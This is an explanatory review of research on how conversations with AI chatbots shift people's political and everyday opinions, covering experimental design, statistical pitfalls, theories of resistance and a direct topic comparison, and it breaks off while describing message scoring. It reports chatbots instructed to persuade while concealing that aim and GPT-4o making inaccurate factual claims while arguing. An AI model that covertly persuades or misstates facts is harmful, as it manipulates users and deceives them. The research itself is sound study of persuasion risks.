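# How AI conversations change political and non-political opinions

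## What is measured when a chatbot changes someone's opinion

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. People consult these chatbots about illnesses, purchases and elections. A chatbot can favour one side of a question, sometimes because a company or a campaign has instructed it to, and several research groups have tested how this affects people's opinions. In the usual experiment, a person states an opinion, discusses it for a few minutes with a model that argues for one position, and then states the opinion again. On average, people move towards the model's position. How far they move varies with the topic, and one might expect political convictions to shift less than a preference between two investment funds or two food supplements.

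Testing that expectation requires clear definitions of "change of opinion" and "political", because researchers have used both terms in several ways.

### A typical experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a design that later researchers have borrowed. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and covered 707 political issues. Each participant was randomly assigned one issue, rated three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and briefly explained the rating in writing. Psychologists call such an evaluation an attitude, and the rating given at this stage is the prior attitude.

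A computer then randomly assigned most participants to talk to a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could last from two to ten turns. Participants could stop after two and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same three statements again. In one experiment, the researchers followed up a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

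The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Suppose the people who talk to the model start at an average of 40 and finish at 50, while the control group starts at 40 and finishes at 42. The effect is 8 points, not 10, because the control group moved 2 points without any persuasion. Random assignment makes this comparison fair because, apart from chance, the groups are alike at the start. Researchers usually adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

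An effect of 8 points is an average, so everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved 80 while the others stayed where they were. It does not mean that 8 people in 100 switched sides, although researchers often call a step on the scale a "percentage point".

What a measured effect means depends on what the control group did, which differs from study to study. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, the 164 people in the control group did not talk to an AI. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the control group watched a 30-second video on an unrelated subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which covered public policy, finance and health, the control group read cards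 that also argued for one side. This is a much harder comparison, because it measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The same chatbot could show a large effect when compared with an unrelated video and a small one when compared with persuasive cards.

### Why a before-and-after change can mislead

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, reported that a chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points in their control group. They were testing warning labels, not the chatbot itself, so all 1,500 participants talked to the same persuasive chatbot and the control group simply saw no label. The 12.6 points are therefore a before-and-after change, like the 10 points in the invented example, and this experiment can't show how much of it the chatbot caused. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled groups can be attributed to the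 labels, because participants were assigned to them at random.

Opinions can shift between two ratings for reasons unrelated to the argument. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, mention that people get used to the experimental setting and that time passes. Comparing two treatments does not solve this problem unless a third group receives neither. Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, made this point about a Swedish trial of two kinds of telephone counselling for alcohol problems. Patients tend to seek treatment when their problems are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway, so similar improvement in both groups does not show that both treatments worked. By the same reasoning, if people move 10 points on taxes and 10 points on diets, and the study had no group without a conversation, the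 chatbot may have been equally persuasive on both topics or persuasive on neither.

Part of the unprompted movement is regression to the mean. Any single rating contains some luck or carelessness, so an unusually extreme first answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In *The need to control for regression to the mean*, Yu and Chen (2015) asked 13 students to rate 280 photographs of faces. After each rating, the students were told that a group's average rating was on the screen but hidden from them. The computer had set this "group average" above, below or equal to the student's own rating. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again. When Yu and Chen analysed the results as earlier researchers had done, the students seemed to have conformed to the group's opinion, which none of them had seen. This happened because faces with high first ratings had more often received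 a lower "group average", and high ratings tend to fall on a second try. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the apparent conformity disappeared.

Researchers who analyze only the people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start can mistake ordinary drift in answers for persuasion. Someone who hastily answers 20 may answer 30 the next time without having talked to a chatbot. If the researchers select control participants by the same rule, those participants' answers will drift too, and subtracting that drift leaves the effect of the conversation.

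Subtracting the first answer from the second does not correct for the limits of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument. Someone who starts at 0 can only stay there or rise, so a careless second answer can look like a change of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues for their first set of conversations partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for change in both directions. That room may differ between topics, though. If half the public answers 0 or 100 on abortion and nearly everyone answers between 40 and 60 on a brand of toothpaste, equally good arguments can produce very different average changes even if people are equally open to them.

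Demand effects are even harder to remove. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly to please them. A control group that watched an unrelated video doesn't solve this problem, because only the people who talked to the chatbot know which way their opinions are supposed to move.

The best general evidence on demand effects comes from *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), which repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected. On average, this did not change the results, even when participants could earn money by answering as expected, though payment did make a difference in some experiments. One reason Mummolo and Peterson give is that participants in an ordinary survey experiment see only one version of the material, so they have trouble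 working out the hypothesis. But when a chatbot argues for higher taxes for nine minutes and the participant is then asked the same question about taxes again, the hypothesis is easy to guess.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's labels give more direct evidence on whether participants change their answers to oblige the researchers. One group saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that aim. Attitudes in that group moved by 6.3 points, about half the shift in the group without a label. If participants had been moving mainly to oblige, knowing the aim should have made them move further. The result is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a prominent warning about persuasion may also suggest that a sensible participant would resist.

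Other researchers try to hide the aim from participants. The chatbot experiment on public spending in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave participants no hint that the framing of the arguments was being tested. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants found a persuasive chatbot and a control chatbot about equally convincing, and the researchers concluded that people had not noticed the influence. The ratings don't establish this, because a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it no more convincing than another.

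### Comparing effects between topics

Not every study uses a scale from 0 to 100, so researchers often report a standardised effect, *d*, which is the effect in points divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, seeing the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points, or *d* = 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Standardising can make opinions on divisive topics look harder to change, because a wider spread of answers lowers *d*. If answers on a less divisive topic had half that standard deviation, the same 6.8 points would give a *d* of 0.5.

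When the outcome is yes or no, researchers usually report an odds ratio. Suppose one in five people who read a card change sides (odds of 1 to 4), compared with one in three who talk to a chatbot (odds of 1 to 2). The odds ratio is 2, but the share of people who change sides is only about 1.7 times as high in the chatbot group. The result also depends on how researchers define changing sides. Akbulut and colleagues counted a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the side being argued, so with a midpoint of 50, a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

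Researchers use an interaction test to check whether an effect is larger in one situation than in another. If a chatbot moves people by 8 points on a tax and by 12 points on a choice of phone, the interaction is the 4-point gap, and the test shows whether chance alone could easily have produced it. A moderator is a feature that makes an effect larger or smaller, such as the topic or a person's prior attitude.

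Researchers sometimes skip this test and conclude that two topics differ because they found a significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) on one but not the other. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) gave an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error, or typical margin of chance, of 10. The effect of 25 is clearly significant and the effect of 10 is clearly not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. Makin and Orban de Xivry list this error among their common mistakes and recommend comparing the two effects in a single test.

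A non-significant gap does not prove that two effects are equal, because a small study can miss a large difference. To support a claim of "no difference", researchers can set a margin in advance and test whether the true gap lies inside it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for a label that told people only that they were talking to an AI, and ruled out any effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

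### Four things "political" can mean

A topic may be political because it concerns what government should do, the public is divided on it, people hold firm views on it, or people's views on it are linked to their party or identity. The issues Chen, Kalla and colleagues used tend to have all four properties in the United States: a $15 minimum wage, cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the right of transgender people to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as.

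Many topics have only some of the features that make a topic political. Government decides how far a garden shed must stand from the fence, but hardly anyone has an opinion about it, and parties rarely take a position. Loyalty to a football club has nothing to do with government, but many supporters are more attached to their club than to the party they vote for. Nearly everyone firmly believes there should be a fire brigade, so the existence of this public service causes little disagreement.

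So if people in an experiment change their opinions less on the minimum wage than on a food supplement, the result does not show which of the four properties caused the difference. A political issue may also lack some of these properties. For example, an average rating near 50 can come from a public split between 0 and 100 or from one that does not care much, so an issue with moderate average support may be deeply divisive or of little interest to most people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their 60 policy issues because an earlier experiment had found relatively strong persuasion on them, and they say that their results apply to issues of that kind.

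The useful category for studying resistance to persuasion is the contested topic, one on which the public is divided and many people hold firm views, whether or not it involves government. Psychologists call this firmness attitude strength, and its signs include how extreme a view is, how certain the person feels and how much the subject matters to them. They also count resistance to change as a sign of strength, but if a view is called strong because it did not change, then "strong views resist persuasion" is true by definition. A fair test therefore has to measure certainty or importance before the conversation starts.

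### Persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot that changes someone's opinion may have helped them, because people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with an openly stated aim, so that the person can examine and reject the argument. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance through misrepresentation, false urgency or an appeal to guilt. On their account, manipulation wrongs the person even when it fails, so an experiment that finds no change of opinion doesn't show that the chatbot behaved well.

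A measured change in opinion also doesn't show whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. The 8-point change in the invented example could have come from an accurate statistic about hospital waiting times or from one the model made up, and the ratings would be the same. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts people who changed their minds, however that happened.

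Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations show that rational persuasion can be hard to separate from persuasion by false claims. Models persuaded best when instructed to supply facts and evidence, but with those instructions only 62% of the factual claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It isn't clear that the errors did the persuading, since a different model did not become more persuasive when told to invent information. A participant whose opinion moved 10 points in such a conversation had weighed the evidence offered, perhaps well, but had no way of knowing which parts were false.

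## Theories of why contested opinions resist persuasion

Psychologists and political scientists developed most explanations of why people hold on to political opinions before chatbots existed, to account for how voters respond to speeches, advertisements and newspaper articles. Six of these explanations also apply readily to conversations with a language model. Any of the six could explain why someone moves only two or three points on immigration, so a small shift doesn't show which is right. They differ on whether a new fact would move the person further, and on whether an argument can push people away from the position it supports, which researchers call backlash. The political scientist Alexander Coppock doubts that political opponents are especially resistant to persuasion, because in his experiments people on both sides of an issue respond to the same argument by about the same amount.

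### Attitude strength

The psychologists Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick, who edited a 1995 collection of research on attitude strength, describe strong attitudes as lasting ones that guide what people think and do. Such attitudes are hard to change. Someone who stops opposing abortion may also have to reconsider a religious belief and some friendships, whereas someone who switches toothbrush brands has nothing else to rethink. A person who has defended a view many times also has replies ready for the usual objections.

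One theory is that political opinions resist persuasion only because more people hold them firmly. If so, a chatbot should have less effect on people who were more certain, or cared more, before the conversation, and the subject itself should matter little. A devoted birdwatcher could be harder to persuade about binoculars than an indifferent voter about tariffs. The difference between political and non-political topics should disappear when researchers compare people who care equally about both.

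Attitude strength doesn't explain why someone holds an opinion firmly. One person may be sure about the minimum wage because she has read twenty studies on it, and another because all his friends agree. They may report the same certainty but respond differently to a new study, or to learning that their friends have changed their minds.

### Bayesian updating

In the Bayesian account, named after a theorem about probability, a person's opinion is an estimate with some uncertainty around it, and so is the position a chatbot argues for. The person's new opinion is an average of the two that gives more weight to the more certain one. If both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the change of opinion is

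shift = (message position − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)

The prior mean is the person's prior attitude. The variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which here measures one person's uncertainty rather than the spread of answers across a group.

Suppose a chatbot argues for a position of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and two listeners who start at 30 both treat the argument as having a standard deviation (SD) of 20. The first listener's own view also has an SD of 20, so she moves by 50 × 400 / (400 + 400), or 25 points. The second is much surer of his view, with an SD of 5, so he moves by 50 × 25 / (25 + 400), or about 2.9 points. Both listeners take the argument into account, using the same rule.

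Distrust of a source can reduce opinion change as much as certainty does. In a draft of his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines climate sceptics who think there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. They read a report that the earth is warming, but they believe scientists would be 99% likely to write such a report if climate change were real and 98% likely if it were not. Under Bayes' rule, the report raises their estimate from 1% to only 1.01%. A voter who thinks a chatbot would defend its position whether or not that position was true should move just as little.

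People also update slowly on questions that have nothing to do with politics or their identity. Coppock describes experiments from the 1960s in which people saw two urns, one with mostly blue balls and one with mostly red. They then watched a series of draws from one of the urns and judged which urn it was. They changed their estimates by less than Bayes' rule requires.

People with firm priors should therefore shift slightly towards the chatbot's position, and shift more when the evidence is more precise or they trust the source more. Backlash would occur only if they took the argument as evidence for the opposite. Coppock points out that this exception makes the general theory impossible to refute, because a researcher can explain any response by choosing suitable assumptions about how people interpret the evidence. The formula is testable only because it fixes those assumptions in advance.

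### Arguments people have already heard

A prior can be firm because the person has already heard a lot. In the example, the less certain listener moves from 30 to 55 and becomes more certain, with an SD of about 14. A second, independent argument of the same quality moves her by 8.3 points, and a third by 4.2. A second argument that only repeats the first contains no new evidence and should not move her at all.

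The political scientist John Zaller gave a fuller account of this process in his 1992 receive-accept-sample model. A person has to receive a message, which means noticing and understanding it, and then accept it, which is less likely if it clashes with their outlook. When a pollster asks for an opinion, the person samples from the accepted ideas that come to mind. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at spotting the ones they disagree with, so attention to politics can make them harder to persuade.

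Advertisements often fail because nobody watches them. In a chatbot experiment, participants have to read the argument and reply to it, so resistance must come mostly from the acceptance step. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* accounted for both steps when comparing the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with the cost of ordinary campaigning. Zaller's sampling step could also explain why effects fade, because the chatbot's points are fresh in the mind right after the conversation but compete with more considerations a month later.

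Campaigns run by people can have very little effect when voters have already heard most of what they say. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine original experiments in the same paper also had an average effect of zero. Campaigns persuaded voters in two rare circumstances. Some succeeded when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect when it was measured immediately, but that effect decayed.

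Some voters can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman described how Working America, a labour organisation that canvasses voters, used early experiments to find persuadable groups. Some of these groups remained persuadable until election day. In one state, sending canvassers to the persuadable groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition.

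Party loyalty could also explain why campaigns fail, so Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, looked for a case in which loyalty and information predict different results. In four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 US presidential election, they found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Broockman told the website The Ringer that they had tested hundreds of messages about Donald Trump and none had worked, and he contrasted Trump with Joe Biden, who was much less familiar to voters at the time. A voter's party was the same whichever candidate the message described, so loyalty alone does not easily account for the difference, although the two candidates differed in more than familiarity.

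If saturation explains the resistance, a chatbot should be more persuasive about an obscure ballot measure than about a famous candidate, and people who know a topic well should change their opinions less. The chatbot should also lose much of its influence if researchers remove the facts from its arguments. A chatbot may give voters new facts that a campaign leaflet would not, because it can answer each voter's particular question.

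### Motivated reasoning and identity

People may also have reasons to want a conclusion to be true. Psychologists distinguish the motive to be accurate from a directional motive, the wish to reach a particular answer. According to theories of identity protection, this wish comes from belonging to a group. For example, someone whose friends, church and neighbours all oppose gun control would suffer socially for changing sides, while their private opinion has almost no effect on the law.

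In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge proposed that the motive to defend an existing opinion might lead people to rate opposing arguments as weaker, spend more effort refuting them, and look for material that supports what they already think. In one of their experiments on gun control, which Coppock reviews, students rated four arguments on each side. They rated the arguments they agreed with more highly, spent more time reading the opposing arguments, and wrote more criticism of the opposing arguments when asked to list their thoughts.

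A person motivated to defend a belief would use a conversation with a chatbot to argue back. Their opinion should shift less when the chatbot attacks a belief they value than when it defends one, and an unwelcome fact should sway them less than it would someone with no stake in the answer. Taber and Lodge went further and reported polarisation, in which people exposed to arguments on both sides become more extreme. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had made a similar claim in 1979 after showing people articles on capital punishment.

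Coppock accepts that people dislike and criticise unwelcome arguments but disputes that they polarise in response. He objects that the 1979 study measured attitudes poorly and did not assign information at random. In Taber and Lodge's test of polarisation, students chose whether to read arguments from the Republican Party, the National Rifle Association, the Democratic Party or Citizens Against Handguns. Supporters and opponents of gun control mostly chose arguments for their own side, so the two groups could have moved further apart even if both were persuaded by what they read.

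David Redlawsk, Andrew Civettini and Karen Emmerson later ran an experiment that randomly varied how much unwelcome information participants received. As Coppock summarises it, small amounts had little effect and larger amounts moved people in the direction of the information. The researchers concluded that motivated reasoners resist unwelcome information up to a tipping point, while Coppock thinks it is simpler to say that more information is more persuasive.

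The absence of backlash does not rule out motivated reasoning, though. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Andrew Little argued that motives often weaken the effect of information without reversing it. James Druckman added that Coppock had not measured or manipulated anyone's motives, so his experiments could not show that motivated reasoning was absent.

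### Party cues

A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands. It can be a sensible shortcut. For example, someone without time to study a trade bill may trust a party whose past decisions they liked. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, note that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have found that such cues change opinions on policy. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking?* describes an experiment in which people who learned how the parties had voted in Congress moved their positions closer to those of their party's politicians.

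Party cues can change opinions, but they explain resistance to persuasion only if they also make people less responsive to arguments from the other side. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested whether Democrats and Republicans responded less to an argument when they learned that their own leader, Biden or Trump, took the opposite side. The experiment covered 24 policy issues and used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. The leaders' positions changed people's attitudes, but the arguments remained about as persuasive as before. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand explained that people had treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, by Brailey and Kelly, reanalysed the experiment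 and confirmed the result.

The experiment suggests that people respond to both an argument and the leader's position, even when the two effects cancel out. If an argument raises support for a policy by 5 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 5, a person who encounters both ends up where they started, which can look as if they ignored the argument. The main limitation is that the experiment presented the leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that partisan media usually add, so a full campaign by a person's own side might make them less receptive than the experiment found.

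A chatbot that argues about policy without mentioning parties should therefore be able to persuade partisans, even when they already know their leader's position. Facts may also weaken the influence of party cues. In two large experiments by Tappin and McKay, information about a policy had this effect, but encouraging people to think harder did not.

### Forewarning and persuasion knowledge

People listen differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. In 1977 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran experiments on forewarning, which gives listeners a chance to prepare counterarguments before the message arrives. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a broader idea, persuasion knowledge. People learn what persuaders want and how they operate from a lifetime of advertisements and sales pitches, and become more guarded when they recognise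 a tactic.

Wariness of persuasion could make political opinions harder to change than everyday ones, even if people held both equally firmly. Many people expect spin in a discussion of taxes but may take a vitamin recommendation as ordinary help. If so, a chatbot that openly argues for the vitamin should lose much of its advantage over one that argues about taxes. Warning people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them should also make more difference for the vitamin, because people are already wary when the topic is taxes.

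*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings about AI persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of fifteen political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5 in the other. Some first read that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by about 48% (95% confidence interval, 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect.

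So people could still become more suspicious, even about politics. The reduction did not differ significantly among the political topics, but the experiments included no everyday topic and have not yet been peer reviewed. The halving resembles the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label showing the chatbot's instructions, and it also fits the Bayesian formula. For the less certain listener in the example, a warning that raised the argument's SD from 20 to about 35 would cut the shift from 25 points to 12.5, even if the listener thought of no counterarguments.

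### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock argues that people with opposing views respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount, so they remain about as far apart as before. In an example he gave to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data*, evidence that free school lunches reduce the number of dropouts could increase support for the policy among both people who already favored it and people who opposed it.

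One of Coppock's experiments used a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5% and attacked the tax authorities. Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned people to read the article or not, first in an online sample of about 1,000 Americans and then in a sample of journalists, lawyers and others who work close to government. Among people who did not read it, Democrats and Republicans were more than one point apart on a seven-point scale in the online sample and about 2.5 points apart in the professional sample. In both samples, reading the article moved members of both parties between half a point and one point towards the flat tax.

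In the experiments Coppock collected, a typical effect is about 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. He would call the responses of Democrats and Republicans similar even if Democrats moved by 3 points and Republicans by 5, a difference that a large enough experiment would detect. He claims more firmly that backlash is rare, and none of the experiments in his book found it.

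He argues that people often mistake annoyance for backlash. He imagines a progressive whose uncle spends a family dinner defending Trump's border wall. Her liking for the uncle drops from 90 to 8, but her support for other kinds of border security rises from 20 to 25 because some of the uncle's points were reasonable. Similarly, someone who complains that a chatbot was biased may still have changed their mind after talking to it.

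Coppock sets group cues aside, although the progressive in the example becomes slightly more hostile to the wall itself because she associates it with people she dislikes. John Sides and Eunji Kim, who took part in the discussion of his book, considered this omission a serious limitation because most political messages outside experiments come with a party or group attached. Opinions also don't always move in parallel across groups. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 groups of Americans that one series of polls tracked, but Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on abortion since the 1980s. Coppock notes that people may have changed parties to match their views on abortion, so the trend doesn't prove that the same arguments moved the two parties' supporters in opposite directions.

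Parallel persuasion is the claim that different groups of people move by similar amounts on the same topic. People could still move further on some topics than on others. For example, Democrats and Republicans might each move 5 points on taxes and 10 points on a food supplement. Coppock's evidence does weaken one common reason for expecting such a gap, which is that people shut out political arguments from the other side.

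### Telling a firm prior from a motivated one

The man in the earlier example starts at 30, is very sure of his view and moves 2.9 points. A second hypothetical man also starts at 30 and is much less sure, with an SD of 20, but he dislikes the chatbot's conclusion. He persuades himself that the argument is unreliable and treats it as having an SD of 80 instead of 20. His shift is 50 × 400 / (400 + 6,400), which is also 2.9 points.

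Researchers can tell firm people from motivated ones by testing whether they respond unequally to welcome and unwelcome arguments of the same quality. Suppose a chatbot argues for a position of 10, with an SD of 20, and both men would like to believe it. The motivated man now takes the argument at face value and moves 10 points towards it, while the firm man moves 1.2. Stronger evidence against their view would not necessarily distinguish them. If the motivated man always multiplies the SD of an unwelcome argument by four, the formula gives both men the same first shift for every such argument, however precise it is.

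Even then, people might honestly think the unwelcome source is worse. In a second version of Coppock's example, sceptics believe that only 5% of studies are good and that good ones would nearly always find climate change to be false. By Bayes' rule, they should give a study that supports climate change a 0.05% chance of being good, and one that rejects it a 51% chance. Mistaken beliefs alone can therefore produce what looks like bias, without any wish to be right.

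To isolate the effect of wanting a conclusion, an experimenter would have to change how much someone wants it without changing their knowledge or trust. When researchers paid people for correct answers about political facts, the answers improved, but the money may have just made people try harder. Coppock knew of no study that had directly changed how much a person wanted a particular conclusion.

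### A test with customised messages and conversations

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used a chatbot to test two ways to overcome resistance. Customisation fits the argument to the listener, and elaboration gets the listener to think hard about it. According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, careful thought about a good argument produces larger and more lasting change. Motivated reasoning suggests a risk in elaboration, because a person who thinks hard about an unwelcome argument has more opportunity to refute it.

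In May 2024 the researchers ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting position in one of four ways:

- a single general message
- a single message based on the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
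- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change

The control groups read or talked about board games. The researchers expected the four methods to become more persuasive in the order listed.

Neither customisation nor conversation clearly improved on the general message, and effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest method and had no significant effect on views about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between methods of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so any benefit from customisation or conversation was probably small, at least for short conversations with paid participants. The methods also did not differ significantly among people who started with liberal, conservative or neutral views, so there was little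 sign that interaction helped persuade one group and provoked another.

The results fit Coppock's view that people move slightly towards the arguments they hear. They also fit his distinction between persuasion and liking, because people who moved closer to their opponents on immigration did not generally come to see them as more reasonable. But Argyle and colleagues did not design the experiments to explain differences between topics. GPT-4 moved people with liberal positions further on schools than on immigration, and the researchers could not tell whether its arguments about schools were better or people's views on schools were less fixed. Participants with a clear opinion heard only the opposing side, so the experiments could not compare how people respond to welcome and unwelcome arguments.

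### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are about a chatbot that argues for one side of a contested topic. "No difference by topic" means the chatbot would change people's opinions as much on an everyday topic as on a contested one.

| Explanation | Small shift | Backlash | Larger effect of new facts | No difference by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude strength | Yes, among people who are certain or care a lot | Not required | Unclear; depends on why the view is strong | If people hold both views equally firmly |
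| Bayesian updating with firm priors | Yes | No, under the formula above | Yes, if people trust the facts | If certainty, trust and distance from the message are equal |
| Information already heard | Yes, where the debate is familiar | Not required | Yes; this is the central prediction | If the arguments are equally familiar |
| Motivated reasoning | Yes, for unwelcome arguments | Possible; Taber and Lodge expected it, Little did not | Weaker, because people discount unwelcome facts | If neither topic touches a valued belief or identity |
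| Party cues | Yes, if cues block or offset the argument | Possible, if the chatbot is linked to the other party | Yes, if information weakens the cue | If no party position is known or mentioned |
| Forewarning and persuasion knowledge | Yes, where people expect persuasion | Possible, but not required | Weaker, because people suspect selective evidence | If people are equally suspicious on both |
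| Parallel persuasion | Yes, and similar for opposing groups | Rare, unless group cues are present | No specific prediction | Possible, but the thesis compares people, not topics |

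## A direct comparison of a political and a non-political debate

A fair test of whether political opinions are harder to change compares both kinds of topic in one experiment, with the same model and rating scale, and assigns topics at random. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether Americans would resist a chatbot they believed to be Chinese, but they also expected people to be more defensive about politics. People's ratings changed by about the same amount on both topics, but their written messages moved towards the chatbot's position more slowly in the political debate.

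### The two debates

The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific in April 2026, matching the population on age, sex and ethnicity. The final sample of 403 people was 33% Democrats, 39% independents and 28% Republicans. A computer randomly gave each person one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". Both came from a list of debate topics in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), but the researchers added the word "Some" to the first.

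Participants rated their agreement by choosing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, so nobody could give a neutral answer. Quotas kept the numbers of supporters and opponents roughly equal on each topic. Participants also dragged a small circle marked "me" towards a larger circle that stood for the topic, to show how much they saw the topic as part of themselves. The overlap averaged 25 out of 100, so the typical participant did not identify strongly with the topic.

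Participants then saw a short description of the chatbot, which introduced it as either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. The model received the participant's first rating and an instruction to argue for the opposite side. Participants wrote three messages of at least ten words each, with copying and pasting disabled, and then rated the statement again.

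### Ratings before and after the debate

The chatbot argued for the statement with some people and against it with others, so Liu and colleagues reversed the supporters' ratings so that a higher number always means closer to the chatbot's side. A supporter who first chose 80 and later 60 goes from 20 to 40. After this reversal, everyone starts at 0, 20 or 40.

The average rose from 25.41 to 35.78, an effect size of *d* = 0.59. (This *d* seems to divide the change by the spread of individual changes, about 17.6 points, rather than by the spread of answers.) A change of 10.4 points is about half a step on the scale. Nobody could move half a step, so the average must combine people who moved one or more steps with people who did not move or moved the other way.

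The average change in opinion did not differ significantly between the two topics (interaction F = 0.51, p = .475). With 403 people, an F of 0.51 corresponds to a gap of only about 1.3 points between the average changes. If topic made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time.

The researchers also tested whether they could rule out a gap larger than *d* = 0.28 in either direction, the smallest difference their sample could reliably detect, and they could (p = .024). But 0.28 is about 5 points, which is large compared with an average change of 10. If people had moved 8 points on surveillance and 12 on social media, the chatbot would have been 50% more effective on social media, and the gap would still have been within the margin.

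They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 14.27, meaning the data were about 14 times as likely if the topics did not differ as if they did. The approximation they used assumes in advance that large differences are quite plausible, so the result is stronger evidence against a large difference than against a small one.

### How the researchers scored the messages

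Liu and colleagues also analysed all 1,209 messages that participants wrote, because a rating shows someone's final opinion but not how they argued. They had not planned the details of this analysis to test a hypothesis, and they call it exploratory.

The researchers' main scorer was GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model. They gave it the statement and one message at a time, without the chatbot's replies or any information about the participant's group, and it rated from 0 to 100 how far the message agreed with the statement. They then reversed these scores in the same way as the ratings.

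Two other methods used embeddings, which turn a sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers treated each list as a point in space, drew a line from the statement to its opposite, and measured where each sentence fell along it. One embedding program was specially trained to tell opposing opinions apart, and the other was a general-purpose program from OpenAI.

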